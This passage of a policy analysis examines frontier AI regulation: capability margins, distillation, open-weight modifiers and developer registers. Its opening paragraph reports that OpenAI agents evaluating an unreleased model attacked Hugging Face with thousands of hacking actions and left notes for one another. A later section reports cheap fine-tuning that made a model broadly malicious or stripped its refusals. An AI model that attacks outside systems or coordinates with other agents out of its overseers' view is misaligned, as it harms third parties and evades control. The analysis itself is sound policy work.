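Timing is the largest weakness, because evaluators can't test a model until it exists. Mitchell reports that, by Hugging Face's count, two OpenAI models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. According to an account that Nolan relays, OpenAI researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. Yet in August officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. A review at that stage can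 protect the public from a bad launch, but it comes too late to prevent harm during the developer's own testing. The framework limits employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, but it would address internal use better if the government also tested earlier versions at fixed points during training.

Testing only after training is an even bigger problem for a prohibition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits. If a developer can confirm such a trait only by testing a finished system, it may not learn that the system is illegal until it has built it. A reporting duty avoids this problem because a developer can report a new ability once it finds it.

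Using spending or compute as a first filter would restore some advance notice. A company that spends $1 billion on AI would know early that its models would be evaluated, though not what the evaluators would conclude. The regime would still miss cheap models unless evaluators also tested models from smaller companies when they came out.

### Measuring the distance from the leader

A relative test doesn't have to be as vague as "state-of-the-art". A regime could set one up as follows:

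1. Choose a set of tests and combine the results into one score.
2. Decide whether to include only released models or also those that developers use internally.
3. Record the best score of each developer. The highest is the leader's score, S.
4. Cover every developer whose best score, s, is within a set margin of m points, so that S − s ≤ m. Alternatively, find the first date on which any model reached s, and cover the developer if that was no more than M months ago.
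5. Repeat the calculation on fixed dates.

If GPT-5 leads Epoch AI's index with 150 points, a test that covers models within five points of the leader would include Kimi K2.5 (148), Grok 4 (147) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (146). It would leave out GPT-4, which is 24 points behind, though a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover it.

Choosing the margin is harder than this example makes it look. The table applies several invented margins to the best open-weight developer, using figures Artificial Analysis and Raschka published in autumn 2026.

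| Rule | When | Distance behind the leader | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points | Artificial Analysis index before its October revision | 3 points | Yes |
| Within 5 points | The same index after the revision | 12 points | No |
| Within 90 days | 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | Yes |
| Within 90 days | 3 December | 93 days | No |
| Within 12 months | 3 December | 93 days | Yes |

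In the first pair of rows, a company leaves the regime because a private firm improved its own index. A margin in points means little without a fixed scale, so a regime would have to reset it whenever the tests changed. A margin in months carries over more easily between indexes, but it still depends on the tests. Given the lags in the LessWrong analysis, a six-month margin would include the best open-weight developers if measured on public tests but exclude them if measured on private ones.

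In the second pair, Moonshot leaves after 26 days only because time has passed. A regime could avoid this by measuring each model's lag on the day of its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag would then stay at 64 days.

Counting unreleased models would change the results again. If Anthropic had an internal model three months ahead of its public ones, every competitor's lag would grow by three months unless that competitor also had an unreleased model. A regime that relies on public models underestimates the leader and can't place a company that hasn't released a model, such as Safe Superintelligence.

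For a slowdown, the margin should match the time the members want to gain, since they can't gain more than their lead over the best developer they leave out. Gaining the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for would require a margin of 12 to 24 months. On current estimates, even a 12-month margin would include all the leading open-weight developers.

During a slowdown, it also matters whether the margin is measured in points or months. Suppose every developer has been improving by one point a month, and an outsider is 14 points, or 14 months, behind the leader. The leader now slows to half a point a month while the outsider continues at the same pace. After four months, the leader has gained two points and the outsider four, so the gap is 12 points, and a 12-point margin would include the outsider. But the outsider is still 14 months behind, because it has only reached a level that the leader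 passed ten months before the slowdown began. A 12-month margin would not include the outsider until month 16, when it is only six points behind. A regime that limits pace should therefore use a margin in points, despite the trouble of keeping the scale fixed, because a margin in months would include a fast follower very late.

An absolute test makes more sense for audits, because the need for an audit depends on the harm a model can do, not on its rank. If the leading developer's score rose by 20 points, a relative test would release most of its competitors from audits the same day, even though none of their models had become safer.

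If a rule looked only at ability and used the 12-month margin that a slowdown needs, it could also cover a great many companies that have never trained a large model themselves. Anyone who downloads the public weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and adapts them has a model only about three months behind the leader.

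## Covering developers who build on other developers' models

A company that adapts Kimi K3.1 Pro skips pre-training, the most expensive step in building a strong model, because Moonshot has already paid for it. A company that uses distillation still trains its own model, but saves money by using a stronger model to produce some of the training material. Either company can come near the frontier while its own compute stays far below the thresholds in the American laws. Anyone writing a rule to cover such companies has to decide how much of the original developer's work to attribute to them.

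### What distillation costs

Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes ways to use a teacher besides training the student on its answers. A developer can extract the step-by-step reasoning behind those answers, have the teacher clean up other training data, or have it grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning.

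Training the student is cheap. One with 30 billion parameters that trains on 5 trillion tokens needs

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^23 FLOP,

which is slightly less than a hundredth of the American threshold and less than a tenth of the European one. At the earlier assumptions of $2 an hour for an H100 and 40% utilisation, that costs about $1.3 million.

Generating the teacher's answers can take much more compute than training the student. A teacher with 500 billion active parameters would need 5 × 10^24 FLOP to write all 5 trillion tokens, more than five times the compute used to train the student. If the teacher's owner charged $10 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $50 million. A distiller therefore has good reason to take most of its training text from elsewhere and buy answers only for the skills it most wants.

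A developer can save still more by starting from open weights. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, includes this project among many others. If each example had 10,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs less than $100 in chip time and is too little for any plausible compute threshold to cover.

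### How much ability passes to the student

Some of the clearest public measurements come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of which included R1's written reasoning. Separately, it trained the same Qwen model with lengthy reinforcement learning and no teacher. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

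| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

The student did much better than the model trained by trial and error, but it trailed its teacher on all three tests, with roughly nine tenths of the teacher's scores. It also depended on Alibaba's pre-training. Unlike most distillers, DeepSeek could use R1's complete reasoning, which many American developers hide. All three tests have answers that a program can check, so the results are weak evidence of how the student would do on long, open-ended work.

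Nobody outside the Chinese companies can make the same comparison for their strongest models. CNAS says this would require training a model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data. Outsiders have neither the data nor the original model, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI has tested some public distilled models and found meaningful gains on specific tests, but this is weak evidence about a company's overall progress.

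Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on a standard programming test than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because programming skill may be easier to extract, but Chinese developers may also have chosen to use their scarce compute on the skills that customers pay for.

It can even be unclear whether a model counts as distilled. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer who uses a GPT model's answers to train a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text. The tool then prepares a large amount of training data for another model. The model trained on that data derives partly from GPT, but it would be hard to say how much.

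### The dispute over Chinese distillation

American developers made the first accusations. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba of using about 25,000 more accounts, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions, and Google reported similar attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

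On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also said that DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns but did not claim that it directed them.

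A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, Chinese officials had privately defended distillation as a standard technique when US Commerce Department officials raised the allegations in Chengdu in July. The US official added that they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

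Distillation is standard practice. Google distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger ones, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. In July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a letter urging policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised data collection. The White House makes a similar distinction. Trump's technology adviser Michael Kratsios called legitimate distillation "vital" and objected to "large-scale, covert" campaigns, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The American developers who have complained mainly object to fake accounts and broken terms of service.

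The two sides disagree more sharply about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, took a similar view in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said that distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. She has no obvious reason to defend Chinese companies, though she testified before the agencies published their advisory.

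The disclosed volumes suggest that both sides may be partly right. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is less than 3% of a pre-training set of 15 trillion tokens, so these exchanges can't have replaced pre-training. But it is at least 23 times the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1 on worked examples. The exchanges were split among three companies, and MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. Any undetected campaigns would add to the total. Distillation could well be central to these companies' post-training while contributing little to their pre-training.

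The answer matters a great deal for a slowdown. Suppose a share d of an outsider's progress comes from distilling the leaders' newest models, and that this part slows down in proportion when the leaders do. If the leaders work at a fraction r of their old pace, the outsider works at (1 − d) + dr of its own. An outsider that starts L months behind then draws level after T months, where

(1 − d)(1 − r)T = L.

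The slowdown has by then delayed the frontier by (1 − r)T = L / (1 − d) months.

| Share of the outsider's progress that depends on the leaders (d) | Delay with a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months |
| 25% | 5.3 months |
| 50% | 8 months |
| 80% | 20 months |

A slowdown that excludes China's developers could gain much more time than the leading developers' head start suggests if the US government is right about distillation, but it would gain only a little more if the people who know the Chinese companies are right. The effect is probably smaller than the formula implies, because a developer outside the slowdown can keep learning from models the leaders have already released.

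### New York's clause on distilled models

New York's legislators tried to cover distillation directly. The RAISE Act, as they passed it in June 2025, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). An earlier version on the New York State Senate's website had no $5 million floor for distilled models, so even one that cost a few hundred dollars would have counted as a frontier model.

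The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, said the clause was "largely in response to DeepSeek". In *The RAISE Act*, a 2025 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he explained that he didn't want the law to apply only to the first developers to reach the frontier while others, especially overseas, introduced similar risks more cheaply.

The clause would probably have covered few of the companies Bores had in mind. It applied only if the teacher model met the first definition, and Bores acknowledged that it would have missed the early DeepSeek model because o1, which he took to be that model's teacher, was below 10^26. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have counted as teachers either. A distiller also can't easily check whether a teacher model qualifies, since developers rarely publish their compute.

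The cost tests left out even more. The 30-billion-parameter student in the earlier example costs about $1.3 million to train, well below the $5 million floor. The money spent on the teacher's answers might not count towards the floor, because the bill defined compute cost as the cost of compute used in training. The law's duties also applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. On the same price assumptions, Epoch AI's compute estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 implies a cost of about $8 million. Moonshot would have needed to train more than a dozen models of that size, each distilled from a qualifying teacher, before the law applied to it.

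The early version also defined distillation narrowly, as "supervised learning" that trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. This excludes training a model as large as the one that produced the output. It also excludes having a model grade answers for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic's evidence suggests is mainly how DeepSeek used Claude.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes.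 The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 adopted California's definitions. Her stated objection was general, and the distillation clause seems to have been dropped mainly because California's law had nothing like it.

A capability test avoids these problems, because nobody has to prove where a model's training data came from.

### Who inherits the compute of an open model

Suppose a start-up downloads a model that another company trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 10^23 more. The result is plausibly a frontier model under SB 53, because the law counts the computing used for the original training run and for any later modifications "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

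To be a frontier developer under the amended RAISE Act, which uses California's wording, the person training the model must have used, or plan to use, enough computing power to cross the threshold. The start-up used 10^23 operations, and the other company used the rest. On the most natural reading, the other company's compute doesn't count toward the start-up's total, so the start-up isn't a frontier developer and has no duties under either law, although a court could decide otherwise.

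*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, is less clear. It covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, and counts the original run towards that quantity. It doesn't explicitly require the entity itself to have used the compute. A regulator could argue that anyone who fine-tunes a big enough open model is covered, but it is disputable whether fine-tuning someone else's model amounts to having "trained" it.

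Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company becomes the provider of a new model if it modifies a general-purpose model using more than a third of the original model's training compute. The provider carries the AI Act's duties for the new model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of a legal threshold instead. For a model that poses systemic risk, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a third is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

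The table applies the state laws, on their natural reading, and the European guidelines to some invented cases.

| Case | California and New York | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| A start-up adds 10^23 FLOP to another company's model of 1.5 × 10^26 | Start-up not covered | Not a new provider |
| A company adds 3 × 10^25 to another company's model of 8 × 10^25 | Neither company covered | New provider, since it added 38% |
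| A company adds 8 × 10^25 to another company's model of 3 × 10^26 | Modifier not covered | Not a new provider, since it added 27% |
| A company trains its own 30-billion-parameter student with 9 × 10^23 | Not covered | Provider of an ordinary general-purpose model |

In the second case, the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but neither company used more than 10^26. Under the state laws, the model may therefore count as a frontier model even though neither company counts as a frontier developer. Two companies could arrange this deliberately, even if one owned the other, because the laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their compute.

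The European rule handles that case better but gives an odd result in the third. The modifier uses more compute than Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, yet it doesn't become a provider, because the original model was so large. A company can therefore modify a strong model more than a weak one before it acquires any duties. If the same company had no way to estimate the original compute, the limit would be 3.3 × 10^24, and the company would be a provider because it had exceeded that limit many times over.

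A more basic problem is that the compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned an OpenAI model on 6,000 examples of insecure code for about $25. The model became broadly malicious, even on subjects unrelated to programming. Removing a model's refusals can also take very little training. A compute threshold such as one third can help decide who should write a model's documentation, because it identifies companies that have done a lot of work on the model, but it won't identify those that have made it unsafe.

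A rule that assigned a frontier model's full training compute to everyone who modified it would be too broad. A university department or a hobbyist who spent $25 on fine-tuning would become a frontier developer. Colorado's legislators tried a test based on the change itself in SB 205, a law about discrimination by AI systems. It extended developers' duties to anyone who intentionally and substantially modifies a system, especially where the change creates a new risk of discrimination, according to MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation*. A frontier law could do the same for modifications that add a dangerous ability or remove a safeguard. It would still need a definition of "substantially" and a way to identify people who don't want their modifications discovered.

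### Who can carry a duty after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the obvious candidates for any continuing duty are the developer, the people who modify the model, and the companies that host it. Some hosts, such as Hugging Face, mainly distribute files, while others run the model for customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot on their cloud services, according to CNAS.

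| Duty | Original developer | Modifier | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities | Yes, before release | Yes, for its own version | Yes, but without the training records |
| Monitor use | Only on its own service | Only on its own service | Only where it runs the model |
| Report incidents | Only those it hears about | Only those it hears about | Those on its service |
| Withdraw the model | Can stop offering it, but can't recall copies | The same | Can remove the file or shut off access |

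The original developer is best placed to carry duties that apply before release, because it has the training records and the money and can still decide not to publish. New York's amended law fits this fairly well. Its definition of deploying a model includes making it available for modification or copying, so a frontier developer that publishes weights must first publish a report on the model. In the text on the New York State Senate's website, the duty to describe how a developer secures its weights covers only unreleased weights.

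Incident reporting works less well. A frontier developer must report a critical incident involving one of its models within 72 hours of learning about it, but the developer of an open model may never learn that someone used a copy in an attack. New York also lets the public report incidents, so a host or a victim could report one, though neither has to.

Companies that host models can see more than anyone else, including customers' prompts. Axios reports that the Trump administration considered taking advantage of this in 2025 with an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. Such a rule would give a government some influence over models whose developers it can't regulate. It wouldn't affect people who download the weights and run the models on their own computers, which requires expensive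 hardware for the strongest models but doesn't require a company's permission.

A government can also assess models itself. *Red Lines*, a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, recommends that the US Commerce Department publish an assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. These assessments could warn defenders quickly, but they couldn't undo the release.

Any duty that applies after release comes too late for a slowdown, because a member that publishes the weights of its best model loses nearly all of its lead over every company able to run and adapt them. The agreement would therefore have to limit publication as well as training, which makes it much harder for open developers to accept.

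### Whether to exempt open developers

Some governments have left open models out of their rules altogether, as the US did in the White House's August framework and its 2025 export rule. There are reasonable arguments for this. Researchers can study open models in ways that closed models don't allow, and start-ups can build on them without depending on a competitor's prices. Many open developers earn little from their models. A law that held them responsible for every later modification would be impossible to comply with, and would probably lead them to stop publishing.

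An exemption might also limit the power of the largest companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than it fears Chinese competitors. Someone who shares that fear will accept some risk from open models to keep a few companies from controlling the market.

Mistakes in open releases are permanent, because a developer that discovers a dangerous ability after release can only publish a safer version and hope that people use it. Distillation makes this worse, because a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without necessarily acquiring its safeguards. Just Security warns that when a developer then publishes the student's weights, powerful abilities could reach people who want to use them for cyberattacks or weapons.

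A blanket exemption would also leave out the companies closest behind the leaders, since most of them publish their weights. And it would reward companies for releasing a model openly to avoid an audit, at the point where the audit mattered most.

Bores preferred a rule that treats open and closed models alike and lets developers choose how to keep the risk acceptable. Labenz found this persuasive and hoped it would push open developers to invest in new safety methods. In practice, the rule is harder on open developers because they can't rely on monitoring or on cutting off a dangerous user. That seems a fair consequence of giving up those controls, provided the duties apply only to models that could cause grave harm.

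The EU's AI Act exempts developers of freely licensed open models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. This is more sensible than a blanket exemption, but it depends on identifying the risky models, and the strongest Chinese models may fall below the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk.

A more precise exemption would free open developers from the duties to monitor users and recall copies, but keep the duty to test before release. The tests would have to include versions that the developer had fine-tuned to remove the safeguards, since other people will make such versions soon after publication. The early RAISE bill came close to this. It would have required a developer's safety protocol to describe how its tests assess whether someone could modify the model, or use it to create another frontier model, in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

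## Registers of developers

Whichever test a regime chooses, someone has to apply it to each company. The easiest arrangement is to require developers to apply it themselves and report the result, while the government keeps a register of those that come forward. China has published such a register since April 2024. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models that pose systemic risk. New York's register opens on 1 January 2027, and the FRONTIER Act would create a federal one in the United States.

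### When a developer has to file

The same company would have to file at very different times in different places. Suppose a start-up decides in January 2027 to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It trains the model from March to June and launches it worldwide in September. By then it has spent $1.2 billion on AI. Its sales pass $50 million in October and $500 million in December.

The start-up would file first in the EU, by early February, because it knows in January that its model will exceed 10^25 FLOP and has two weeks to notify. China's duty applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, so the start-up would file there when it wanted to offer the model to the public. The FRONTIER Act, if it were already in force, would make the start-up a large developer on 1 November and give it 90 days to register, until 30 January 2028. In New York it would become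 a large developer on 1 January 2028, when its 2027 revenue begins to count.

A year's delay does little harm if the register is for sharing incident reports, but it could ruin a slowdown, because both American registers would list the start-up only after its model had been on sale for months.

Even the European duty may miss models that a developer never means to sell. Zhang Ying's Huxiu article *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models still in internal testing.

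The European Commission expects notification from providers "when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models", which sounds broader. Its *General FAQ* also counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example if the use is essential to a service for other people. But the FAQ describes the duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that used its best model only for its own research outside Europe could probably stay off the register.

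### What the registers contain

| | EU AI Act | New York (RAISE Act) | FRONTIER Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | Models with systemic risk | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Generative AI services, and apps that run on them |
| Trigger | Knowing that a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP or will | A model above 10^26 and more than $500 million of revenue last year | A model above 10^26, with more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending in 36 months | Offering a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
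| Filed with | The Commission's AI Office | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A new Under Secretary of Commerce | The national internet regulator, or local offices for apps |
| Cost of not filing | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1,000 a day | $10,000 a day | Warnings, or suspension of the service |
| Entries | No count in the Commission's guidance | None before 1 January 2027 | None, since it is still a bill | 1,245 services and 955 apps |

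The Chinese figures are for the end of October and come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 services and 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The number of services grew by two thirds in the next ten months, and the number of apps more than doubled. Very few of the entries can be frontier models. The entries are also products rather than developers, so identifying China's leading labs from the list would require another test.

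The European list should be much shorter. Epoch AI had counted 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). But neither the FAQ nor the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* mentions the list or gives the number of models notified so far.

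The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company's disclosure statement to give its business names, its offices in the state, three contacts and its main owners. The statement doesn't have to mention any models. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes. The state office can ask for more, and it would learn a lot from the name of each frontier model and the date its training began.

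A private company must list everyone who has owned 5% or more of it at any time in the past five years, but for a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, would therefore list fewer owners once it had done so. US securities law already requires public disclosure of most holdings above 5% in listed companies, which may be why New York's legislators accepted the difference.

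The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, repeats these requirements almost word for word but requires renewal every year. Its sponsors added the register when they turned part of the draft Great American AI Act into this separate bill. The draft had no such filing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The federal register might also replace New York's. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency duties on AI developers for catastrophic risks and is aimed at laws like the RAISE Act.

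### Who checks the entries

Filing in China seems to involve a real review. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), companies in Beijing had filed 216 large models by February 2026, and filing took about two months on average even after officials began guiding applicants individually. Officials would not need that long just to record a form.

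The EU started more gently, with a year in which developers had duties but the Commission could not fine them. In March 2026 an AI Office official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but that larger ones were hesitant to share information, including a legally required summary of their training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). So well-known companies can be as unhelpful to a register as obscure ones.

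On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers and saw the requests, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects providers to have checked for themselves whether their models are general-purpose and whether they pose systemic risk.

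*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received a request, mainly those not yet in informal contact with the office. Huxiu names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic received one.

It is much harder for a company to stay silent once the European Commission has written to it with a direct question. A developer can say that it misread the threshold until it gets the letter, but then it has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for a false, incomplete or misleading reply. This power to ask is probably the best feature of the European system, though the Commission can write only to companies it knows about.

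Efficient models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 can get onto the list only if the Commission designates them. But in February the Commission made the criteria for designation a lower priority for 2026, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

### Companies that stay off the register

A register that relies on developers to file lists only those that know they meet the test and admit it. Some others will fail to file by mistake, for example because they misjudge whether synthetic data or another developer's compute counts towards the threshold, and a company that wants to avoid being listed won't file.

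China's experience gives a rough idea of how much activity can occur outside the rules. In July 2026 the internet regulator said the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of entries on the register three months later. Many of those products may have broken other rules, so the figure doesn't show how many had failed to file.

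Fines for not filing are small in the United States. A developer that ignored New York's register for a whole year would owe $365,000, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue that qualifies a company as large. If it thought it had a one in five chance of being caught, the expected fine would be $73,000. Filling in the form costs less than that, but a company that files also concedes that it is a large frontier developer and has to publish and follow a risk framework, duties it could avoid by not filing.

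The FRONTIER Act's daily fine would total $3.65 million over a year. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply, because it covers violations of the whole section that contains the registration duty. Europe's maximum is much higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts it at the greater of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with €10 billion of turnover could owe €300 million.

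A large fine has little effect if nobody discovers the omission. Employees are the most likely to know about an undeclared model. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a tool for complaints, and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. California and Illinois require frontier developers to tell employees about their legal protections and to let them report problems anonymously within the company. These measures work best when a project employs hundreds of people, and will work less well if AI agents do most of the engineering, because fewer employees would know about a model. Mirendil, for example, says it needed only one researcher to pre-train a coding model.

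China also uses customers to encourage registration. An app that runs on a filed model must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in a prominent place or on its product page. Users can see if the number is missing, and the app's developer has a reason to choose a model that has one. A government could get a similar effect by buying AI services only from registered developers. Neither method would reach a company that has no customers, such as Safe Superintelligence.

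Audits can correct a register entry but rarely lead to a new one. An auditor might find a second model above the threshold in a developer's training logs, or discover that the developer left out an affiliate's revenue. An unregistered company has no auditor, so to find it, officials need information from someone else, such as the compute providers that rented it chips.

### Keeping secrets out of the register

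Registration can reveal commercially sensitive plans. If a government published each notification when it arrived, competitors would learn that a lab was about to start a large training run, perhaps eight months before the model's launch. A start-up that had kept its plans quiet would lose more from this than Google would.

The two American registers avoid most of the problem by publishing only a list of companies. Both texts keep contact details off the public list, but it is unclear whether owners' names will appear on either one. The FRONTIER Act has a more careful rule for the reports developers publish about their models. A developer may black out trade secrets or security details, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and send the government a complete copy.

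Confidential filing creates a different risk, because a government database of every lab's training plans would be an obvious target for spies. The European Commission makes providers send documents through a secure platform called EU SEND, which protects them in transit but can't prevent a later leak. Collecting less is safer, and a register needs to show only that a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and who is responsible for it. The exact figure can stay in the developer's own records, where an inspector can check it, and the model's name can go on the public list the day it is released.

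### Registering developers before regulating them

Some proposals would create a register before any other rule. In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the Carnegie Endowment's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly called for one in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They argued mainly that governments could not regulate large models sensibly while knowing so little about what companies were building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would need something similar between countries, because the smallest training runs it would monitor cost only about $14,000 at the prices assumed earlier.

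Existing registers mostly cover only the developers already chosen for the heaviest duties. New York, for example, requires only those companies to register. A start-up with no revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP has to report serious incidents but doesn't have to register. The EU has a lower tier for general-purpose models trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP. Their developers must keep technical documentation, but they generally hand it over only when the AI Office asks, so the office has to find them first.

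A regime could instead have a wide outer tier whose only initial duty is to register. For example, it could include any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.4 million, or that spends more than $100 million a year on AI. Developers could register on a one-page form, listing their owners, a contact, whether they publish their model weights, and the size of their largest training run to the nearest factor of ten. The compute test would cover the developers of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 if the regime had jurisdiction over them, and the spending test would cover a start-up that met it before training any models.

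The main advantage is that mistakes near the line would matter much less. If registration starts at 10^26, some of the most important companies can argue about whether they are covered. If it starts at 10^24, companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are far above the line, and the doubtful cases are mostly small developers. Officials would also know how to contact every company when they lowered a threshold or needed to warn developers about a newly discovered weakness. Failure to register would be fairly easy to prove, because a prosecutor would only have to show that the company had done a training run of that size, not that the model was dangerous.

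Even this tier would miss some developers. The 30-billion-parameter student model described earlier falls just below the threshold, and someone who only removes an open model's safeguards uses far less compute. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would include the student model but also a great many harmless projects.

Developers might reasonably worry that a simple registration form would turn into a licence. China's filing process takes months, and critics already describe the White House's voluntary framework as licensing in practice. The law could guard against this by making a registration valid as soon as the company submits it, so that officials could not refuse or delay it. Any further duties would then have to depend on a separate test, such as measured capability, which the register would only help officials apply.

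## Reports from companies that rent out computing power

A developer that rents its chips can't hide the size of its order from the compute provider, even if it leaves its name off a register. If providers had to report their largest customers, officials could compare the names with the register and write to any company that was missing. This could reveal even a start-up with no products or users.

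### How visible a large run is

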